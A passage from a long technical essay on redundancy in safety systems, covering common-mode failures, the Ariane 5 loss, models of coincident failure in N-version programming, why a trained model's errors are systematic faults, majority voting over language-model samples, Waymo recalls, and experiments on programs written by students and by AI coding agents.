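The other result is closer to the vehicle's case. Ammann and Knight took inputs on which a program had failed, altered them slightly and ran the program again. The probability that it failed again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. A miss caused by a reflection may well disappear when the camera moves by 30 cm, but one caused by a person's crouching posture probably won't, because the person is crouching in both images. Even if the second viewpoint corrected half of the learned misses, 0.05 injuries a year would remain.

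### Comparing and voting

Stopping the vehicle whenever the two channels disagree would not catch the learned error either, because both models classify the path as clear and the comparator detects no difference.

A low rate of disagreement between channels could be falsely reassuring, since the channels may be good or merely alike. The identical pair disagrees on a demand only when a hardware fault affects one of the channels, which happens on about 0.0002 of demands, or once in 50 years. Learned misses, which the comparator does not detect, are five times as frequent. Two independent channels with the same miss probability would disagree eleven times as often as the copies but would be far safer.

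Identical copies can also outvote a channel that is right. Suppose the designer keeps both cameras, adds a laser scanner that misses 0.0011 of people independently of the model, and has the vehicle brake when two of the three signal danger. Whenever the model makes its learned error, the two copies outvote the scanner, so injuries stay at 0.10 a year. If the designer removed one camera and let either remaining channel apply the brakes, injuries would fall to 0.00012 a year. Unlike with the copies, multiplying the miss probabilities is valid for this pair, provided the scanner really is independent. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report, suggest that a faulty majority outvoting a correct minority may be more typical than a fault that every version shares.

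### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path about 37 seconds after its main engine began to ignite, then broke up and exploded. Its two identical inertial reference systems, one active and one backup, had both failed. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces both failures to the same calculation.

Both units ran software that came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One part of it aligned the unit before lift-off and had no purpose afterwards, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4 this allowed a quick restart after a late hold in the countdown, which happened once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need the feature, but its engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have software in common.

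The alignment routine calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can hold nothing above 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause an error in such conversions. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload under 80% and partly because they reasoned that the three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was true of the horizontal value on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

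The value became too large and the conversion failed. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such exception, so the backup stopped at 36.7 seconds. The active unit hit the same error about 0.05 seconds later and also stopped. The main computer had no working unit to switch to, so it read the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned so far from its direction of travel that the air tore it apart.

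The Board attributed the shut-down rule to a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures. The rule makes sense for those failures, because if a chip in one unit breaks, that unit should stop and let the other take over. But here the software had switched off two working units, and a third copy would have processed the same number and stopped too.

Nobody had tested the units with simulated data from an Ariane 5 flight, and their specification did not include the new trajectory. The Board concluded that such a test would have exposed the fault. Its recommendations included never allowing a sensor to stop sending its best available data, and counting software failures when deciding which components are critical. The European Space Agency also announced a review of how its rockets manage double failures.

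### Why separately written versions still fail together

If the two units had run software written by different teams, one of them might have handled the number correctly. But Eckhardt and Lee showed mathematically that such programs do not necessarily fail independently, even if the teams work in complete isolation. Engineers therefore cannot assume that multiplying the programs' failure probabilities gives the probability that both fail.

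In Eckhardt and Lee's model, chance determines both which input arrives and which program a team writes, out of all those that programmers might write for the task. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of these possible programs that fail on it. Eckhardt and Lee call θ the intensity of coincident errors, while Littlewood and colleagues call it the difficulty of the input.

For any given input, two separately written programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². To find how often both fail in use, one has to average θ² over all the inputs. The average of a square is always the square of the average plus the variance, a measure of how widely the values spread:

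P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the value we would get if the channels failed independently. The second can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult, apart from inputs that practically never occur.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that any one program fails on a hard input with probability 0.1, and that no program fails on the other 99%. A single program then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.001² = 0.000001 of inputs, but they actually do so on 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, which is 100 times as many. When the first program fails, the input must be a hard one, so the second fails with probability 0.1 instead of 0.001. The failures are correlated because both programs face the same hard inputs, even though the teams that wrote them did not influence each other.

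This corresponds to a failure correlation ρ of about 0.1. In general, ρ is the variance of the difficulty θ divided by p(1 − p), where p is the mean of θ. The variance is largest when every input has a difficulty of either 0 or 1, so that all programs succeed on it or all fail. Then ρ is 1, as it is for identical copies.

The same effect occurs in hardware. For the two switches, the average failure probability of one switch is λT/2, and squaring that gives (λT)²/4. The correct value for an independent pair is (λT)²/3, which is higher because both switches are most likely to have failed late in the interval between tests. The difference, (λT)²/12, is the variance of one switch's failure probability over that interval. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, extends the argument to components whose failure probability varies with their surroundings, since a harsh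 environment makes both more likely to fail at the same time.

Eckhardt and Lee also worked out what happens under a majority vote. In one example, a single program fails on 0.0002 of inputs on average, almost 99% of inputs cause no failures, and no input causes more than a tenth of programs to fail. Pushing the system's failure probability below one in a billion would take five versions if they failed independently, but it takes 17 under Eckhardt and Lee's model.

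More versions can make failure more likely. If 60% of all possible programs fail on an input (θ = 0.6), a single program fails on it with a probability of 0.6, a majority vote of three with 0.65 and a majority vote of five with 0.68. As the number of versions grows, failure on that input becomes almost certain. Eckhardt and Lee think this effect is perhaps highly unlikely to outweigh the benefits in a system. Adding a second version can't increase the risk of failure when one correct version is enough to trigger the safe action, because both versions fail with probability θ², which is never greater than θ.

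They had no measurements, so they chose illustrative distributions of difficulty and called for data. Experiments have since found the excess of joint failures that the model predicts. Most recently, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reported it for programs written by AI systems.

The model describes the average reliability of all the pairs that teams might have written, not the reliability of a particular pair. Two actual programs may happen to fail on entirely different inputs and never fail together. Estimating θ for even one input would take a large number of separately written programs. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that nobody can claim a failure probability of one in a million for a pair merely because each version fails once in a thousand; somebody has to measure the pair itself. Fixing the faults that turn up may also change the measured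 result, and *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

### Methods with different weak points

Eckhardt and Lee assume that every team draws from the same population of programs, so what is hard for one is hard for all. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop this assumption. They consider what happens if a project forces its teams to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θA for one and θB for the other, and the average of their product gives the joint failure probability:

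P(both fail) = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, and then the pair does better than two independent versions would.

Suppose that each method has its own hard 1% of inputs, on which it again fails with probability 0.1. If the same inputs are hard for both methods, the pair fails on 0.0001 of all inputs, as before. If half of the hard inputs coincide, the pair fails on 0.00005, and if none do, it never fails. Independent failures would give a rate of 0.000001, so the pair does better than independence only if fewer than one in 100 of each method's hard inputs are also hard for the other.

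For the vehicle, this favours the laser scanner over a second camera with a model from another supplier. A crouching person is hard for the model to detect, but not for a scanner whose beam passes low enough. Clothing so dark that it reflects little of the beam may be a problem for the scanner but not for the model. But some demands are hard for both, such as a person who steps out from behind a rack at the last moment, and a few of those would be enough to make the pair no better than two channels that fail independently.

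According to Littlewood and Miller, it is theoretically possible for versions to fail together less often than they would if they failed independently. For some systems in which one working channel is enough, they derive the best way to distribute different methods among the versions. For a two-out-of-three vote, they find no simple rule that doesn't depend on conditions nobody can check in practice.

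Forced diversity also has drawbacks that the formula doesn't include. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used diverse software in the flight controls of its A320, while Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers, which help catch mistakes in the requirements. A mistake there would have affected every version, however different the programs were. Both companies used different processors in the redundant channels.

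## Why does a trained model's wrong behaviour count as a systematic fault?

The calculations for the warehouse vehicle assumed that a copy of the model misses the same people as the original. Some safety assessors would dispute this. Developers test a model on images they kept out of its training and report the share of wrong outputs, much as a manufacturer reports how often a switch fails, so these assessors class the model's errors as random faults. The classification matters because an identical second channel helps only against random faults.

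### Where learned errors come from

Training data can lack a situation. Suppose the vehicle's developers filmed people walking and standing, but nobody crouching. Then nothing in the training determined what the model would output for a crouching person. The output may be right, but either way it follows from the weights, so a copy with the same weights produces it too. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the problem by fitting a straight line to a handful of points. All but one of the points have the same horizontal position, so the remaining point alone determines the slope, and an error in that point makes the line wrong.

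A software recall in 2026 may be a real example. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, recalled the software of 3,791 vehicles because they might slow down and then drive into standing water, according to the US road safety regulator (NHTSA, 2026). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes an empty taxi that came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April. Waymo left the field for the cause blank, so it is unclear whether the training data had too few floods.

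Wrong labels harm a model even when it has plenty of training data. Suppose the people who labelled the images marked a person only if they could see a face. An image of someone walking away with a box is then labelled "no person", and training adjusts the weights to fit that label. Braband and Schäbe point out that a single misclassified example near the border between two classes can make a model misjudge a whole neighbourhood of similar inputs. A copy of the model has its border in the same wrong place. If the same people also labelled the test images, the test counts these misses as correct, so the measured error rate does not include them.

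Developers also have to specify how bad each kind of error is, and they can reward the wrong thing. Suppose one in ten dark images shows a person, but the model cannot tell which. If the training objective counts all errors equally, "clear" is the best output for every dark image, because it is wrong 10% of the time and "person" is wrong 90% of the time. The model therefore learns to miss every person in these images. If a miss counted 20 times as much as a needless stop, the expected damage per image would be 0.1 × 20 = 2 for "clear" and only 0.9 for "person", so the vehicle would brake. A copy of the model makes the same trade-off as the original. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2021) mentions a US algorithm that produced racially biased health risk scores, which were used to help allocate care. The algorithm predicted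 what patients would cost, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones.

A model can also rely on a cue that merely accompanies the right answer. Petersen and colleagues list a system that diagnosed hip fractures mainly from patients' traits and hospital procedures, almost regardless of the X-ray, and a skin cancer detector that reacted to surgeons' markings on the skin. Such a model can do well in a test as long as the cue and the illness also occur together in the test data. In the warehouse, the cue could be the yellow vests that all the staff wear. When a visitor comes in without one, both cameras film the visitor, and the missing vest misleads both copies of the model.

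Finally, the environment can change after training. Petersen and colleagues give the example of a system that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays but did poorly on images from other sites. Schneider and Steimers (2023), in *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz*, an article for workplace safety specialists, warn that a finished model cannot adjust to new surroundings, and that outdoors even the weather and seasons change them. They consider continued training during operation only a theoretical solution, because the system cannot check itself well enough and may get worse. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo's taxis froze and blocked other cars when a power failure in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, but they do not say whether a trained model was responsible.

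A model's weights are the same as on the first day, even when a changed environment makes it unreliable after a period of good service. From the outside this looks like wear, but it can affect two copies at the same time, even if they have worked well together for years.

### What is random about an error rate

Suppose developers test the vehicle's model on 10,000 images of people and it misses ten. They report an error rate of 0.1%, which is in one sense a probability. But if they run the same images through the frozen model again, it misses the same ten people.

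The error rate combines two things:

error rate = sum over all inputs of (probability that the input arrives) × (1 if the model gets it wrong, 0 if it gets it right)

A trained model is fixed and a copy of it is identical, so chance determines only which inputs arrive. Squaring the error rate to get the probability that both copies fail would be correct if the second copy judged a different person, chosen at random, but in the vehicle both copies judge the same person in the path.

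The formula also explains why an error rate can change without any change to the model. If people crouch on one demand in 1,000 and the model misses every crouching person, this error causes 0.1 serious injuries a year. In a warehouse where staff often pick goods from the bottom shelf and crouch on 20 demands in 1,000, the same model causes two serious injuries a year. An error rate is therefore incomplete without a description of the inputs.

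### The dispute among safety engineers

Braband, of the train maker Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, nevertheless propose to count a model's errors towards the permitted rate of random failures. They argue that IEC 61508 requires predictable behaviour. Developers of ordinary software achieve this by following the standard's methods until the remaining systematic faults are negligible. They see a trained model as a statistical procedure that will always make some errors, so engineers can only predict its behaviour statistically.

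One example is a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by one measured number. The two groups overlap, so wherever the developers set the threshold, some "left" objects fall on the wrong side. Suppose 2.5% do. The developers know each group's average and spread only from a sample, so they add another 2.5% in case their estimates are off, for a total of 5%. A level 1 safety function may fail on up to 10% of demands, which leaves 5% for the hardware.

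This calculation is sound for one channel, and it avoids seriously underestimating the risk. If engineers classify the errors as systematic and therefore assign them no number, the estimate for the warehouse vehicle includes only hardware faults and gives 0.01 injuries a year instead of 0.11. But engineers who call the errors "random" may square the error rate when they add a copy. An object beyond the threshold is beyond it for both copies, so the two would wrongly sort 2.5% of "left" objects together, not the 0.06% that squaring gives, unless the overlap came from measurement errors that differ between the two sensors.

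According to the traditional view presented in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), engineers cannot measure software failures as they measure random hardware failures, so developers use increasingly rigorous methods for higher safety integrity levels. Khlaaf also sees major limitations in applying these techniques to AI. One difficulty is that reviewers cannot look for a wrong rule in millions of weights as they can by reading a program line by line.

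Braband and Schäbe later moved some way towards this view in *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications* (2022). They note that an error found in validation will recur whenever the same data recur, and probably when similar data do, and that one "could" interpret this as a systematic error. This raises the question of whether a company may put a safety system into service when it knows of inputs that the system gets wrong. The company could exclude those inputs and similar ones, or insist on a validation without errors, but new errors may still appear in operation. Braband and Schäbe expect that people will have to tolerate some rate of wrong decisions, and they still want to include it in the permitted failure rate.

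They estimate that rate with a simple rule. If a model makes n decisions in a test and all are correct, its error probability is at most 3/n with 95% confidence. This bound comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n. To show that the warehouse vehicle meets its limit of 0.0002 misses per demand, the developer would need 15,000 test demands without a miss, or 150 years of work for one vehicle. Like the earlier estimate from 1,000 test demands, the rule assumes that the test data represent the real environment. Braband and Schäbe add that the environment must not change.

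ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, uses different terms. It deals with vehicles that behave dangerously although nothing in them has broken, because the design cannot cope with some situation. The standard calls this weakness a functional insufficiency. A triggering condition is a specific condition in a driving scenario that sets off the dangerous behaviour, such as a low sun that dazzles a camera. A carmaker may therefore refuse to call the missed crouching person a "fault", while a machine builder calls the same event a systematic fault.

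Triggering conditions separate the error rate into how often the condition occurs and how often it then leads to a failure. For the warehouse vehicle, a person is crouching on one demand in 1,000, and the model misses that person every time. Adding a copy of the model changes neither number, but adding a laser scanner that detects crouching people reduces the second. If the model missed only 60% of crouching people, "crouching" would be an incomplete description of the trigger. The model might, for example, miss them only against a dark background. Whatever the full trigger was, both copies would miss largely the same people.

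So both sides have a point: a learned error has a rate, but it is the rate of a systematic fault.

### Models that draw their answers at random

Some models' outputs do depend on chance. A large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the program that runs it usually draws one at random, so the same weights can produce different answers to the same question. Repeating the question and taking the majority answer is a form of identical redundancy in which, unusually, the copies can give different results.

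Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the wrong one with probability e. A majority of five independent samples is wrong if at least three of them are:

P(majority wrong) = 10e³(1 − e)² + 5e⁴(1 − e) + e⁵

For e = 0.3 this gives about 16%, so the vote nearly halves the error. For e = 0.7 it gives about 84%, so the vote increases the error, as it does for separately written programs on very hard inputs. With 25 samples the figures are roughly 2% and 98%. Voting removes the random variation between samples and leaves the answer that the weights make most likely. On some questions that answer is wrong, for the same reasons that a model without randomness would be wrong.

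If a model gets half of all questions wrong 30% of the time and the other half wrong 70% of the time, a single sample is wrong 50% of the time overall. Taking the majority of five samples makes the answers much more consistent, but they are still wrong 50% of the time. A user also cannot tell the two kinds of question apart by the level of agreement, because about 70% of the samples agree with each other in both cases.

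Real questions are not so neatly balanced, so the value of agreement has to be measured. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used results from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. They collected 265,000 answers to 394 different exam questions from three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, drawing 50 answers each time they put a question to a model. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and the others from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. The participants compared models of different sizes and also tried asking one model to reason step by step.

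Ding then found that the majority answer was more often right when more of the 50 samples agreed, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation, which would be 0 if there were no relationship, ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across twelve combinations of model, instructions and question set.

Samples from GPT-4.1, the largest model, agreed with each other most often, but relying on that agreement improved accuracy least. On the science questions, at least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of the results, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. A user who accepted only these answers would have done little better than one who accepted every answer, since 52% of all GPT-4.1's results on these questions were wrong. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for every participant who asked them, although the participants had written their own prompts.

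Some of the agreement had nothing to do with the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini still chose the letter D only about 15% of the time, instead of the expected 25%. Training leaves behind misleading cues of this kind, and all 50 samples share this one.

Ding also asked three of Anthropic's Claude models 48 of the science questions, with ten samples each. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong option: 10 times out of 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10 out of 14 for Sonnet 4.6 and 6 out of 12 for Opus 4.7. Chance would have produced matches in about 27% to 38% of cases, and the Opus result was not significantly different from chance. Agreement between different companies' models is therefore also weaker evidence than it looks, but there were too few shared errors to show how much weaker.

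The audit has other limits. The participants may have shared code, and nobody recorded which version of each model they used. Ding repeated part of the comparison with a known version from April 2025 and again found that GPT-4.1 agreed with itself more than GPT-4.1 mini did but was no more accurate. The official key seems to have wrong answers for some questions, which makes the models look worse than they are. The study also left out models trained to reason at length before answering, so the 48% figure should not be applied to newer systems.

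Agreement did help save money. In a simulation that stopped sampling once the answers agreed, Ding needed 60% fewer samples for the same error rate. If further samples will only repeat the majority answer, there is no reason to pay for them, whether that answer is right or wrong.

### Two chips that have to agree

Comparing identical copies doesn't reveal an error they all share, but some designers recommend it for that purpose. In *Homogeneous Redundancy*, a page in a catalogue of design patterns, Australia's national science agency CSIRO advises developers to run several identical AI components and accept a result only if they agree. CSIRO recommends this because hardware may produce bad data, and because an AI component may make bad decisions when nobody knew during training what data it would meet in use. Identical components help only with the hardware problem.

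CSIRO's first example is Tesla's driving computer, which contains two AI chips that make decisions by consensus. CSIRO lists the chips as an example of identical redundancy but does not state that they run the same network, and it reports no accident or fault. If they do run the same network on the same camera images, comparing their results cannot reveal an object that the network fails to recognise, as with the warehouse vehicle's identical pair. The comparison can still detect when one chip miscalculates, which is a good reason to have two, but the second chip does not protect against errors of the network.

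CSIRO also mentions Waymo's duplicate brakes, steering and position sensors. These parts wear out and break, so the duplicates work as described on the page.

### Waymo's recall over school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reports that a Waymo taxi had driven around such a bus (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). It inferred from this one incident and the fleet's mileage that similar incidents were likely. The inference is reasonable if the fault is systematic, because every taxi running the same software would encounter school buses sooner or later.

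Waymo filed a recall on 10 December 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explains that its taxis have a function that keeps them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the taxis predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a taxi that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road while the bus's lights were still flashing.

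In the first known case, on 22 September, a taxi slowed to 5 mph and then carried on past the bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. It installed new software in all the affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, before it filed the recall.

This account fits a systematic fault. Waymo estimated that all 3,067 recalled vehicles had the defect. The sensors were working, and Waymo fixed the defect by changing the software. A second computer running the same release would have received the same scene and made the same decision.

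The report does not establish that the fault was a learned error. Waymo does not state whether the prediction method is a trained model, and it left the field for the cause blank. Companies often train models for this kind of prediction, so a learned error is plausible. But Waymo describes the remedy as a change of priorities, after which getting out of the way no longer comes before standing still for a school bus, and a programmer could have written the old priority by hand.

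The incidents continued with the new software. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo taxi in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigators, NTSB. The taxi then drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during that stop. The software and the assistant were very different channels, but the taxi relied on the assistant's answer, so one wrong answer was enough for it to pass the bus. NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

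On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had completed the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The new software may have removed only part of the original fault, or other faults may cause the same behaviour. If most of the later incidents resemble the one in January, even a perfect repair of the prediction method would not have prevented them.

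## Do programs written separately from one specification fail independently?

Copies of a program share its faults, so N-version programming has N teams each write a complete program from the same specification, without talking to each other. All N versions run side by side on the same inputs, and a voter passes on the majority's result. Chen and Avižienis proposed the method in 1978 as a software counterpart to triplicated hardware.

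Supporters of multi-version programming hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes, so that the versions would fail independently and a majority vote among them would rarely be wrong. They also expected to save money, because the vote would hide faults that testing had missed. Knight and Leveson report in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* that one proposal was to order software by mail from hobbyist programmers. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 had two separate programs for its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways turned signals red if its two programs disagreed. But no experiment had been designed to test whether such programs fail independently.

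### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested this in an experiment published in 1986. They gave 27 students, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, the specification of a simple anti-missile system. Each student wrote a Pascal program that reads up to 100 radar echoes, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the task with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program.

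All 27 programs then processed a million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests. Knight and Leveson estimate that a million such inputs correspond to about 20 years of operation.

The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1% of the total, and the average failure probability was 0.0007.

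To test for independence, Knight and Leveson calculated how often programs with these failure rates would fail together by chance. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, the probability that none of them fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

and the probability that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × (p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇))

The probability that two or more programs fail on the same input is 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the probability that none fail and P₁ the probability that exactly one does. If the programs failed independently, this should happen 127 times in a million tests, according to a recalculation in The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, and they needed only 2.33 to reject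 independence at the significance level they had set.

Some pairs of programs failed together far more often than this total suggests. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs and one Californian program on 936. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about 0.3 times in a million tests. The Californian program failed on all 323 of the inputs that the Virginia program failed on.

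About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0° or 180°, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles. This made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37 of the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. That mistake caused only eight joint failures, so programs with the same fault do not always fail on the same inputs.

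### The dispute over the result

Avižienis and several of his former students rejected the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the programming process "casual" and the task small, and argued that a rigorous method would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. In the critics' own experiment at UCLA, six teams had used six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

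Knight and Leveson replied that a vote depends on whether programs fail together, not on whether their faults look identical. Many of the joint failures in their experiment came from seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the programs. The UCLA team had published no test of independence. Its specification also ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes a NASA-led study that used a method close to UCLA's to obtain 20 programs from four universities. That study also found that the programs did not fail independently.

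The critics were right that a better process helps. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* describes a later flight-control experiment that used a stricter method and more testing, after which 11 of the 12 versions had no known faults. But if nearly every version is free of faults, voting among them can correct very little.

Bishop also questions whether the anti-missile task is typical. Suppose a program outputs "yes" if any one of many conditions holds. An error in one condition then affects the output only when all the others are false. Suppose the others are all false on 1% of inputs, and two programs each misjudge a condition on 1% of inputs, independently. Each program fails on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of inputs. Both fail on 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, which is 100 times what squaring 0.0001 would give. Independent mistakes therefore produce correlated failures, because the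 same inputs expose both. The anti-missile specification contains many such conditions, so Bishop thinks it may be close to a worst case. The NASA task left little room for this effect, however, and shared misunderstandings still made its programs fail together.

The specification can also cause shared faults. In one earlier experiment that Bishop reviews, it accounted for 12 of the 104 faults overall, but for 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Knight and Leveson used a specification that had already been debugged in an earlier experiment, and they attribute none of the shared faults they found to it.

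### Worth having without independence

Voting reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and they never claimed it was useless. Their reply gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single versions and 0.00004 for groups of three, which is roughly 18 times lower. If the versions had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been about 0.000001, more than 600 times lower than for single versions. A designer who assumed independence would therefore have greatly overestimated the benefit of voting.

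Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, asks whether a company should put its money into several ordinary versions or one very good one. Using Knight and Leveson's data, he concludes that several diverse channels are significantly better, especially where failures are expensive. Other measurements support part of his argument, that diverse versions beat an average single one. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, put the typical improvement from diversity at one or two orders of magnitude, citing a study by van der Meulen and Revilla of pairs of programs from a competition with many thousands of entrants.

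Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) stress in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* that these are averages, and a company builds only one system. Bishop reports that in the NASA experiment most triples masked every failure, but a tenth of them reduced failures by 20% or less.

The comparison with one very good version is harder to settle. Knight and Leveson objected that hardly anyone had checked whether spending the same money on testing or mathematical proofs of correctness would achieve more. They also warned against relying on voting between versions for airliners, whose critical systems must fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

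### The same task for coding agents

N-version programming stayed rare because three versions cost about three times as much as one. AI coding agents, in which a language model writes, runs and corrects code, have made extra versions cheap. Ron and colleagues therefore repeated the 1986 experiment in June 2026 with the original specification. They paired 23 models with five agent systems and had each of the 23 pairings write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 configurations. Twelve produced no program, five produced one that crashed, and four produced one that gave wrong answers in the 200 acceptance tests. The other 48 programs then ran on a million random inputs.

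Of these programs, 27 never failed, and the worst failed on 10,469 inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the programming language made little difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

One mistake caused most of this. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle may contain them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius were 6, a program with this mistake would wrongly output that the points do not fit.

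Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for all 17,296 possible triples of programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for triples, and 11,844 triples never failed. The researchers call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The published totals suggest where the gain came from. They fit exactly if 18 of the 48 programs fail together on the same 419 inputs and two others fail together on another 10. In that case, the 5,406 triples with at least two members among the 18 fail on the 419 inputs. Another 46 triples contain both members of the smaller group and fail on its 10 inputs. The remaining 11,844 never fail.

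So voting hardly reduced failures from the shared fault. About 38% of single programs had it, and 31% of triples still failed because of it. Much of the drop in the average from 387 to 131 came from outvoting the worst program, which alone contributed 218 of the 387. Without that program, the average would have fallen only from 173 to 123.

Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to parts of the specification that are "particularly hard or ambiguous". The circle conditions are evidently hard but not ambiguous, and the same paper classes the circle fault as an implementation error. The one real ambiguity it identifies is how to compare angles almost equal to a limit, which affected programs from one Gemini model. This ambiguity probably explains the group of 10 inputs, but not the other 419. A clearer specification would therefore have prevented few of the joint failures unless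 it had warned against this particular shortcut.

The table compares the two experiments by failures per million inputs. The last column shows how often triples would have failed if the measured programs had failed independently.

| Experiment | Single program | Triple, measured | Triple, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 student programs, 1986 | 702 | about 40 | 1.1 |
| 48 agent programs, 2026 | 387 | 131 | 0.3 |

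The agents' programs were better on average than the students', but three of them voting together did worse than three of the students'. Voting reduced failures about 18-fold for the students' programs and only threefold for the agents'. The random inputs for the two groups were drawn differently, so the improvement within each group is more reliable than the comparison between them. A threefold reduction would fall short of the 5.5-fold reduction in misses that the warehouse vehicle needs, while an 18-fold reduction would be enough.

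Results from one specification cannot show how agents perform in general. This one has also been public for decades, so the models may all have learned from the same discussions of it.

### How much of the possible gain voting achieves

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues covered many more tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (July 2026). They had twelve language models write programs for 224 programming contest problems in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. They left out very easy and very hard problems, and discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. They ran each remaining program on about 30 further tests, two thirds of them edge cases such as the largest permitted input.

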